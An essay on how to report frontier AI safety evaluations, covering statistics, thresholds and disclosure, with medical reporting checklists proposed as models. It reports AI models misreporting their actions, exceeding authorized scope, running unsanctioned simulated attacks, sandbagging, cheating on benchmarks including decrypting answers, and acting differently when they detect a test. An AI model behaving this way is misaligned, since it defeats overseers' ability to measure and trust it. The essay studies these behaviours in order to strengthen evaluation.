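Suppose a model answers 47 of 100 questions correctly, and experts average 50%. The score is below the expert baseline, but the model might have done better on another 100 questions of the same kind. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent items is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The 95% confidence interval is 0.47 ± 1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53/100), or about 37% to 57%. The interval includes 50%, so the test has not shown whether the model is worse than the experts or as good as they are.

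On a 100-question test, the whole interval falls below 50% only if the score is 40% or less, and above 50% only if the score is 60% or more. Scores from 41% to 59% are inconclusive. With 1,000 questions, the inconclusive range would narrow to roughly 47% to 53%.

The expert baseline is also an estimate, often from a small number of people. If its standard error were 5 percentage points, about the same as the model's, the interval around the 3-point gap would extend from 17 points below the experts to 11 points above them. Drawing the baseline as a single line on a chart hides this uncertainty.

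Developers can avoid many inconclusive results by working out the sample size before testing, which is why STARD has an item on it. *Targeted test evaluation*, a guide to designing diagnostic studies, recommends defining the minimum acceptable accuracy in advance and calculating the sample size from that. An AI developer would similarly decide how low the interval must lie to rule out a capability. If the model's true score is 40% and the threshold is 50%, the whole interval will fall below the threshold only a little more than half the time on a test with 100 questions. With about 190 questions, it would do so 80% of the time.

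### No harmful outputs in 300 tries

The formula gives a misleading interval when a model produces no harmful outputs. After 300 trials without one, the interval is 0% ± 0%, which implies that the model is certain never to produce one.

When a test finds no harmful output, it is better to calculate the highest true rate that could plausibly have produced that result. If the true rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no harmful output in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A model with a true rate of 1% would therefore pass a 300-trial test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper limit is about 1%. In general, this upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

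| Trials with no harmful output | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Even when no harmful outputs are observed, the upper limit on their rate may be 1%. A rate that high would mean 10,000 harmful outputs in a million similar conversations, so "We observed no harmful outputs" is a weak claim without the number of trials. The limit also assumes that the grader detects every harmful output. If it detects only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 2%.

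### Repeated runs of the same items

Both calculations assume independent trials, but evaluators often run each prompt several times. The 300 trials might be 30 prompts run 10 times each. A model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again, so nine repeat runs of a prompt add much less information than nine new prompts would.

The size of the problem depends on how similar the runs of one item are. With *k* runs per item and a correlation of *c* between them:

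effective number of trials = total runs / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

If the correlation is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 independent trials, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 1% to about 5%. If every run of a prompt gives the same result, they are worth only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%. (When no run is harmful, evaluators can't estimate the correlation from the results, so the cautious choice is to count prompts.)

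Repeated runs can also make a score near the threshold look more certain than it is. Suppose the evaluators run the 100 questions 20 times each and the model again averages 47%. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent gives an interval of about 45% to 49%, which seems to rule out expert-level performance. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the correct interval is about 40% to 54%. Evaluators can calculate this interval by averaging the runs for each question and then using the variation across the 100 averages.

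The narrow interval from repeated runs shows precisely how the model performs on those 100 questions, which is enough for comparing two models on the same test. A claim about a dangerous capability needs evidence of how the model would perform on other questions, which repeated runs don't provide. The report should therefore state the number of different items, the number of runs per item, and whether the interval reflects variation across items or across runs.

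Other kinds of grouping have the same effect. McCaslin and colleagues also describe a test of 48 questions, each with about six laboratory steps to check. That makes about 288 steps, but a model that misunderstands an experiment may get all six of its steps wrong.

### Unclear results

Graders sometimes can't tell whether an answer is right or an output is harmful. Suppose a model gets 47 of 100 questions right and 45 wrong, and the other 8 answers are unclear. Counting the unclear answers as wrong gives 47%, below a 50% baseline. Dropping them gives 47/92, or 51%, and counting them as right gives 55%, both above the baseline. The simplest remedy is to report the number of unclear results and the scores with all of them counted as wrong and all counted as right, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on how they are counted.

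A few unclear outputs matter even more when harm is rare. If 3 of the 300 trials are unclear and none of the others is harmful, the upper limit on the harm rate is about 1% if the unclear ones are counted as harmless and about 2.6% if they are counted as harmful.

The result of an entire evaluation can also be unclear, such as when its uncertainty interval includes the threshold. The report should then call the result inconclusive rather than a pass. Ideally, the developer would have decided beforehand whether to respond with more questions, stronger elicitation, or the same safeguards as for a model known to have the capability.

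### How companies state their action levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, it defines a High level of capability, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also requires them during development. Most of the definitions are qualitative. For example, a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. One definition of Critical for AI research is more measurable, requiring a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

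OpenAI connects these levels to test scores by setting "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. When a model crosses one, an internal Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can decide that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or request a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to draw out the capability. OpenAI's leaders then accept or reject the group's recommendations. The framework gives no scores for the indicative thresholds, so the public doesn't know what they are.

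*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Readers can understand this description, but they can't tell from it how many systems count as "many" or whether Astra only just qualified.

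Other companies' frameworks have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. The scores cover only written commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse.

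Model reports could state in advance which results would change the decision, but the STREAM audit found no such statement in the three reports from 2025.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope users had authorized and one on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

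*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the same two weaknesses but gives no pass mark, score or number of runs. The 2025 framework doesn't give them either. Deception is not one of its three main areas, but it appears in a list of possible arguments that safeguards are adequate. There, OpenAI mentions "sufficiently minimal indications" of behavior such as deception without defining what is sufficient. The public accounts therefore show what the tests were about and that the results got worse, but not what standard the model failed.

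The comparison with the predecessor suggests that OpenAI may have used a relative standard, under which a new model should be no worse than the last. Such a standard needs a margin of error. If one model misreported its actions in 2 of 300 runs and the next did so in 6 of 300, the tripled rate could easily be due to chance. A relative standard also permits a slow decline if each model is worse than the last by an amount too small to detect.

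Jackson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI may have relied on different tests, or on results it had before the institute published its own. Outsiders can't tell why GPT-6 Astra was acceptable and GPT-6.1 Astra was not. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, and without a published standard, nobody outside the company can check whether a successor passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

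### Fixed thresholds or judgment

The main argument for fixed thresholds is that one set months earlier is harder to relax when a developer has a finished model and strong reasons to release it. Jackson notes, for example, that some users responded to the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. UK government guidance on AI safety recommends setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and being ready to pause if the safeguards are not in place. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit on risk lets outsiders see when a company weakens its standards. Without one, outsiders have to infer the limit from the safeguards the company chose.

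Those who favor judgment reply that today's tests are too immature to decide anything alone. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted cheating, so the same runs could have fallen on either side of a fixed limit of 100 hours. A fixed limit can also pass a dangerous model if the test underestimates its abilities. OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better methods may appear after release. A committee can take this into account, but a fixed limit of 60% would pass any model that scored 58%. A known limit also encourages people to aim for it. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars.

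OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a more structured form of judgment, in which a company makes a written, evidence-based argument about risk before continuing certain training runs. It also acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues criticize how much discretion companies keep, but accept that some of it may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain.

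The objections to fixed thresholds are good reasons not to let one score authorize a release, but much weaker reasons to set no thresholds at all, because a developer who relies on judgment across many tests will often have false alarms to interpret. Suppose a developer runs five tests on a harmless model, and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, at least one test will raise an alarm 41% of the time. The developer will get used to explaining alarms away, and may do the same with a real one. If the developer decides beforehand how to combine the results, for example by requiring a deeper study after any two alarms, there is still room for judgment, but it is harder to dismiss the alarms one at a time.

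The two sides also disagree more about decisions than about reporting. STARD allows exploratory cut-offs if authors identify them, and a checklist for AI could likewise allow judgment if developers disclose it. The developer would publish the thresholds it had set, the results, and its reasons for any decision that departed from those thresholds. It would need little justification for being stricter than a threshold required, as OpenAI may have been with GPT-6.1 Astra, but if it released a model that had crossed a threshold, it should have to explain why the threshold was wrong.

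### Calibration against real outcomes

Developers could defend their thresholds more easily if they knew what a given score meant in practice. TRIPOD calls this calibration, the match between predicted risks and later outcomes. To check calibration, a developer would have to turn a test result into a numerical prediction, publish it before release, and then count the outcomes.

For common kinds of bad behavior, developers can check test predictions against real use. Suppose tests predict that a coding agent will misreport its work in 0.5% of sessions. After release, the developer checks a random sample of 10,000 real sessions and finds 150 cases, or 1.5%. If the tests predict 1% for the next model and the real rate is 3%, they rank the two models correctly but understate the rate by a factor of three both times. The developer could then correct the prediction for a third model or, better,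 find out what the tests were missing. Checking only the sessions that users complained about would miss the cases nobody noticed.

Safeguards complicate the comparison between predictions and outcomes. If doctors treat everyone with a high predicted risk of heart disease, fewer of those patients will have heart attacks, and an accurate prediction will look too pessimistic. Similarly, a developer that finds a dangerous capability will add filters and monitoring, so a lack of attacks after release would not show that the test was wrong. The developer has to specify with the prediction which safeguards will be active, and should count blocked attempts as well as successful ones.

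Nobody can directly check calibration for rare disasters. Testing a claim that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a biological attack would take thousands of comparable releases. Developers can still check simpler tests against more realistic ones. OpenAI uses laboratory studies and independent assessments to validate the results of its automated tests. If untrained people using a high-scoring model did no better in the laboratory than those using a low-scoring one, the score would be a poor basis for a threshold.

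## What would an AI checklist need that the medical ones lack?

A checklist for AI would need items on how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's abilities, whether the model detected that it was being tested, what they used in place of a missing reference standard, and when the result stops applying. STARD covers these issues only lightly because they are mild for most medical tests. Studies of whether AI helps people do harmful tasks fit a different medical checklist, CONSORT.

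### Effort and budget

Doctors usually treat a normal exercise test as inconclusive if the patient stopped before reaching a target heart rate. Tests of AI agents can also stop too early, but they have no agreed target. Evaluators limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, an agent may read and write on each task. An agent that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was close to finishing.

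The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on simulated attacks against computer networks. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI cites this result in its playbook for outside evaluators as evidence that a score describes a model under a particular budget. The playbook doesn't give the scores before and after, so readers can't tell whether the 59% is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points.

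AISI's later *More compute, more capability* measured how token limits affect time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, using a success rate of 80% where METR uses 50%. For the best current models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. One simulated attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a fixed limit can understate progress as well as ability. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

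AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound, which is weak support for a claim that the model lacks a capability. Yet AISI uses a limit of only 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. The low limit makes results comparable, and AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do.

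Whether a limit is too low depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. OpenAI's playbook matches three kinds of claim to suitable harnesses.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | The setup, the effort and cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for real use |
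| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand | The shared conditions, the cost and the known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack that such an attacker could carry out | The safeguards tested, and the methods, harness and budget used against them |

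A developer can draw the wrong conclusion by using a test suited to one claim to support another. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. A shared harness without this feature might still rank two models correctly, but a low score would not show that either model was harmless.

Low success rates can also mislead readers when attempts are cheap. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success where evaluators can measure it:

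expected cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

If an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $40, a success costs about $800. A reader might be reassured by the success rate but alarmed by how little a success costs. This estimate assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell which one worked.

Evaluation results also depend on the prompt. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) cites a study in which small changes in prompt format shifted some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Those models are old, and current ones may be less sensitive, but evaluators still try many prompts and settings before the final run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to record every configuration they tried, including those they discarded, and why they chose the final one. That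 record would be readers' best evidence of how hard the evaluators tried.

### Whether the model noticed the test

Some patients have higher blood pressure in a clinic than at home, and doctors can check for this with a monitor that the patient wears during the day. STARD's item on blinding covers what the people reading the tests knew, but not what the patient knew. That omission is serious for AI evaluations because a model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test.

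*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family, the newest model did best. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted, or may not act on that recognition if it does.

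Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose, and whether it suspected it was being tested. It created a situation in which high scores might lead the developer to remove some of the model's knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI's report on the model, GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% on one test where it had an incentive to score below 50%. However, 52% of the samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in a counterpart without the incentive. In some samples, the model called it a "sandbagging/deception eval". The high score may therefore not show how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

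The model may have answered correctly because it recognized the trap. Only 0.4% of its answers were wrong, and 48% of the samples showed no clear signs of suspicion. Assuming both percentages refer to the same samples, the model got at least about 99.2% of that 48% right, even if all the wrong answers were in that group (1 − 0.004/0.48). Suspicion the model expressed therefore can't account for the good result. Unexpressed suspicion still could, since a model may recognize a test without saying so.

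Other evidence suggests that knowing the purpose of a test matters more than knowing that it is a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, whereas people usually fear that models will do better when tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

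A small experiment by peralice fits this pattern. Adding one sentence to the prompt, saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The added sentence roughly reveals what the benchmark measures, so it is closer to stating the objective than to just announcing a test. The experiment covered one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

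Awareness can also distort capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers. Awareness can make a score too high or too low, and readers can't tell which if they learn only how often the model was aware.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's model report on Claude Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of whether test awareness made the model behave better or worse. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states and found that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

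The 43% can't be compared with Apollo's 52%, which came from what the model wrote. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that developers' reports use different metrics, some for what a model represents internally and others for what it expresses. Even within one method, Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model could understate awareness by up to 0.08, when the best and worst models were 0.13 apart. They also point out that awareness has no well-defined ground truth, so nobody can say which metric is right.

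A useful disclosure would therefore include:

- how the evaluators looked for awareness, and what counted as a sign of it
- the share of runs with such signs, in each condition
- the results for runs with and without them
- how behavior changed when the evaluators added or removed clues to the test's purpose
- how the model behaved in comparable real use, if anyone has measured it.

The fourth item is stronger evidence than the third. The runs in which the model becomes suspicious may also have the least realistic tasks, so a difference between suspicious and unsuspicious runs could come from the tasks. Changing only the clues that the model is being tested avoids this problem. Sometimes evaluators will have to conclude that the test failed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment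 assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

### When there is no reference standard

Doctors often lack a definitive test too. No scan or blood test can show whether someone has depression, for example. In such cases, medical researchers can ask a panel of experts to agree on a diagnosis, combine several imperfect tests under a fixed rule, or follow patients for a year or two to see who becomes ill.

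An expert panel could likewise review everything known about a model and judge whether it has a dangerous capability. But if the panel relies on the evaluation being assessed, the evaluation is partly compared with itself and will look more accurate than it is. As with calibration, monitoring models after release helps only with common misbehavior.

Latent class analysis estimates the accuracy of several tests without treating any of them as correct. Suppose many patients take three tests, each positive or negative. The results can combine in eight ways, and the shares of patients with each combination add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. Researchers can usually use these to solve for the seven unknowns, which are the prevalence of the condition and each test's sensitivity and specificity. Two tests would provide only three numbers for five unknowns, so researchers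 would need further information.

The method normally assumes that, among patients with the same true condition, one test's errors don't make another's more likely. AI evaluations will often violate this assumption. If three evaluations use the same weak harness, all three will miss the same capable models, and because they agree, the method will overestimate their accuracy. The method also needs results from many models, but a model report covers one or two.

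Deliberately creating the condition that a test should detect seems more promising. Medical laboratories check a test by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and seeing whether the test finds it. AI researchers can train a model to misbehave in a particular way and see whether an evaluation detects it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. Because they had created the behavior, they knew what an evaluation should find. When they adjusted the model's internal activations, it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

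With enough planted cases, evaluators could estimate sensitivity in the usual way. The estimate might be too high, because deliberately trained behavior may be easier to find than behavior that develops by accident, just as severe disease is easier to detect than mild disease. A report should describe how the researchers planted the behavior and should not present the result as the evaluation's general sensitivity.

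No medical substitute for a reference standard works well when a model learns to evade detection. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to hide them. METR considers it impossible to settle this with traditional tests before release, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. A drop in positive results would normally reassure a doctor, but here it could mean either that the model had improved or that the test had stopped working. Developers without a reference standard should say so, name the substitute they used, and explain which of these two possibilities their other evidence favors.

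### Versions and expiry dates

The STARD checklist includes the dates of a study and a description of the test. An AI report needs more detail because the model and its safeguards may change between testing and release.

Apollo tested a "representative checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, a saved version close to the final one. AISI tested the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and OpenAI then changed them. AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI disclosed all of this, so readers know that the outside results apply to something slightly different from the released product.

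Small version changes can have large effects. After AISI published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint of the model. This checkpoint completed a simulated attack that no model had solved before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A reader who knew only the model's name might have applied the earlier, weaker result to the newer checkpoint. The International Network advises evaluators to name the hosting provider as well, because different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance by limiting how much text it can process at once.

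None of the AI checklists described so far appears to include a rule for when a result expires. A simple rule would list the events that require a new test, such as a new checkpoint, a change to the safeguards, access to new tools or a much better harness. Developers would write the list when they publish the result, because they would have too much freedom if they decided later whether a change was important enough to require a new test.

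A result can also become outdated while the model stays the same. Suppose a developer rules out a capability with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and the price of tokens then falls by a factor of 20. An attacker could now buy 50 million tokens for the same money. AISI's estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 at that budget, so the developer's conclusion would no longer cover that attacker. A fixed expiry date would account for gradual changes like this one, which no single event marks.

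Conclusions that rule in a capability need no such date, because a model that has legitimately completed a dangerous task once can still do it until somebody changes the model.

### Trials of people using AI

Some evaluations test people instead of models. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI model. The task is usually a safe substitute for a harmful one. These studies have no index test or reference standard, so most of STARD doesn't apply. If the researchers assign people to the two groups at random, the study is a randomized trial, and CONSORT already covers how to report it.

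Suppose 200 people without laboratory training attempt a difficult procedure, half with an AI model and the internet and half with only the internet. Thirty people succeed in the AI group and 20 in the comparison group, a difference of 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −2 to +22). A developer might report "no significant uplift", even though the result is compatible with the model more than doubling the success rate. The CONSORT checklist includes the size of the effect and its precision, so a report that followed it would show readers this possibility.

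CONSORT also calls for reports to state how many people left each group and whom the researchers analyzed. Random assignment makes the groups comparable only as long as people stay in them. If 20 of the 100 people in the comparison group gave up and the researchers excluded them, that group's success rate would rise from 20% to 25% (20/80), and the apparent uplift would shrink by half. Participants will know whether they have an AI model, but the people who grade their work don't have to, so a report should state whether the graders knew.

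CONSORT would need a few additions for this purpose. Researchers would report the model's version and safeguards, the participants' experience with AI, and any training they received, since an unskilled user may get much less out of a model. They would also specify which tools the comparison group could use. OpenAI's framework defines dangerous assistance in biology relative to the tools available in 2021, but many search engines now show AI-written answers. A trial that gives the comparison group today's internet could therefore show little uplift even if the model far exceeded the 2021 baseline. Researchers could use SPIRIT, the checklist for trial protocols, to fix these choices before recruiting anyone.

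The International Network's guidance doesn't cover human uplift studies, so AI evaluators who want an existing checklist for them have good reason to start with CONSORT.

### A new checklist or a short extension

People who favor an extension can argue that much of the medical checklists carries over. STARD's items on cases, thresholds and missing results need only a change of vocabulary, and medical researchers have already extended STARD and TRIPOD to AI. The additions could be brief. OpenAI's playbook lists six things to report: the claim, the content of the evaluation, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks on validity. Brevity matters a good deal, since a short form at the Nature journals coincided with better reporting, while a long one at PLOS ONE had almost no effect.

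The opposing view is that STARD's structure assumes a reference standard. A developer testing a whole model would mark the reference-standard items "not applicable" and leave the two-by-two table empty. It could complete most of the remaining items yet omit the budget or signs of evaluation awareness, which may determine whether the result is meaningful. Apollo Research argued in 2024 that evaluations needed their own science and standards, comparing the field to early aviation. It also wanted the field to borrow practices from other disciplines, such as statistical hypothesis testing, so a new standard could build on existing methods.

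Existing texts also leave some gaps unfilled. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how to evaluate misalignment, partly because a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change how it misbehaves. The International Network's guidance excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, and it refers evaluators of agents to other documents. An extension of a medical checklist would have little to build on in these areas.

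Whether to extend a medical checklist or write a new one depends on the study. Measuring a grader against human labels is a diagnostic accuracy study, so STARD with a few extra items would do. An uplift trial needs CONSORT with a few extra items. Tests of a whole model are different enough to justify a new list, which should be organized around the claim the developer wants to make and include STARD's items where they fit. Because one model report often contains all three kinds of study, developers would probably find a single document easiest, with a common core and a short supplement for each kind.

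## What stands in the way of adoption, and who could require a checklist?

Developers have understandable reasons to resist a checklist. Some details would help an attacker, staff write model reports under time pressure, and a company that admits a weakness can look worse than one that never checked. These problems have partial remedies, but few developers will apply them unless somebody insists. The European Union's AI Office comes closest to having a journal editor's power to require a checklist, although the detailed reports it receives don't have to be public.

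### Details that are dangerous to publish

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, sorts information about biological safety tests by who should see it. The Forum is an industry group that OpenAI helped found, and the brief reflects its member companies' early thinking.

| Tier | Who sees the information | What belongs there |
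|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations, with full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full descriptions of who might cause harm and how, detailed methods and interpretation, and the elicitation techniques |
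| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies or evaluators | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

A result can move an item to another tier. Evaluators would normally name the models they tested, for example, but not if they had found a weakness that attackers could exploit. The Forum suggests sharing such a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

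The placement of elicitation is the most awkward part of the scheme for a reader interpreting a low score. Many of the experts wanted elicitation techniques in Tier 1, but the Forum did not find enough agreement and suggests publishing a rough version, such as the number of hours evaluators spent or the general kind of technique. Some experts also argued for more openness whenever a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. That seems right, because outsiders can't assess such a claim without knowing how hard the evaluators tried. Techniques that failed to produce anything dangerous are also usually less useful to an attacker, though they might still work on the next model.

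Another problem arises if developers describe reassuring tests at length and alarming ones briefly. A short description then hints at an alarming result, and outsiders learn least about the tests that matter most. Requiring the same minimum detail for every test would reduce this problem. Details such as the number of cases, the runs left out and the grader's error rates rarely help anyone build a weapon.

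ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI Safety Institute, also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies and the developer. But while the Forum would share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so is safe, the Canadian guidance recommends as much openness as possible and treats withholding as a deliberate exception. When a dataset is too dangerous to release, evaluators would still explain how they created and validated it, and could add invented examples.

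McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard offers a way to check details that are too sensitive to publish. It recommends that developers give these details to an independent body. A report loses no credit for leaving them out, provided that it confirms the handover and the body provides a statement about them. STREAM also includes an invented sample answer that replaces the dangerous text with a description of its size, such as four withheld laboratory steps of about 600 words. Readers can't use the answer, but they can see that the test required a detailed procedure rather than a single fact.

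A redaction is easier to judge if the developer explains it. Under California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, developers who redact a required document must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. The evaluation organization SecureBio also indicates whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. A checklist could cover all of this in a sentence or two.

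### Time and cost

McCaslin and colleagues say that errors are more likely in model reports because many teams contribute to each one on tight commercial schedules. They provide a three-page template, and found when writing their own sample answers that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

The total can still be large. About 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria apply to a typical test, and developers can answer the five on interpretation once for the whole report. A report on ten tests would need about 185 answers (5 + 18 × 10). At two or three sentences each, they would fill roughly 20 pages. Much of this material is probably in the report already. Developers can copy some of the rest from other documents, such as the description of a threat from their safety framework, and an outside evaluator can fill in the parts about a test it designed.

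Templates save writing time but not the time needed to produce the information. Suppose a developer wants to measure its grader's specificity on 2,000 harmless outputs, with two people labeling each one. At two minutes per label, that is about 133 hours of work, not counting the time to settle disagreements. A reporting guideline doesn't require this work, since "not measured" is a valid answer. Any developer can therefore fill in the checklist quickly, but one that skips the measurement has to say so.

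Outside evaluators have less money than developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic funding as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. This would also make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one company's approval. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports a recommendation from France's AI evaluation institute for evaluators who can't do everything: first establish which decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision. A light test can then show whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

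### Why candor can look bad

Suppose two developers have equally safe models and use the same grader, which rarely flags harmless outputs but misses half of all harmful ones. It flags 1% of each model's outputs. The first developer measures the grader's sensitivity and reports a corrected rate of 2%. The second reports 1% and doesn't mention the grader. Anyone comparing the two figures will conclude that the second model is twice as safe.

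A voluntary checklist does little about this, because the second developer can decline to use it. If every developer has to answer the same questions, the second will have to write "grader errors: not measured" next to its 1%, and readers can discount the figure. Regulators and customers could go further by assuming the grader is poor whenever a developer gives no error rates, which would give developers a reason to measure them.

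Outside rankings can also reward openness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with "industry-leading transparency" for publishing the principles its models should follow and the standing instructions it gives them. Those documents are useful, but they don't give details of evaluations. A ranking would give developers a stronger reason to follow a checklist if it scored them on individual items, as the STREAM audit did.

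Laws can unintentionally discourage precise disclosure. Under SB 53, large developers face a fine if they break their own published safety framework, so a company that commits to a numerical threshold takes on more legal risk than one that promises to act on "severe" risks. The Future of Life Institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some still lacked quantitative thresholds. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a longer report contains more statements that could be wrong. An exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this risk.

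### Completed checklists and weak tests

A long, well-organized disclosure looks rigorous even when the test behind it is poor. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using a STREAM score to judge whether a model is safe. A company could still advertise its score, and few readers would know what the score leaves out.

Specific questions are harder to satisfy with empty answers. McCaslin and colleagues avoided items such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?", which almost any paragraph would satisfy, and preferred to ask whether someone had independently reviewed the answer key. They also had five people use a late draft to score two model reports, then clarified the wording. The Canadian guidance instead favors flexible templates, on the grounds that rigid rules will encourage gaming. The two concerns apply to different parts of a checklist, since the number of dropped runs can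 be reported in a fixed form but an explanation of why a test is relevant cannot.

Access to an evaluation's raw inputs and outputs is a stronger defense. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A sample of five can easily miss grading errors. If a grader were wrong about 10% of outputs, five random samples would contain no error 59% of the time (0.9⁵). But the AI Office can ask for more, and a developer that knows this has less reason to describe a weak test generously.

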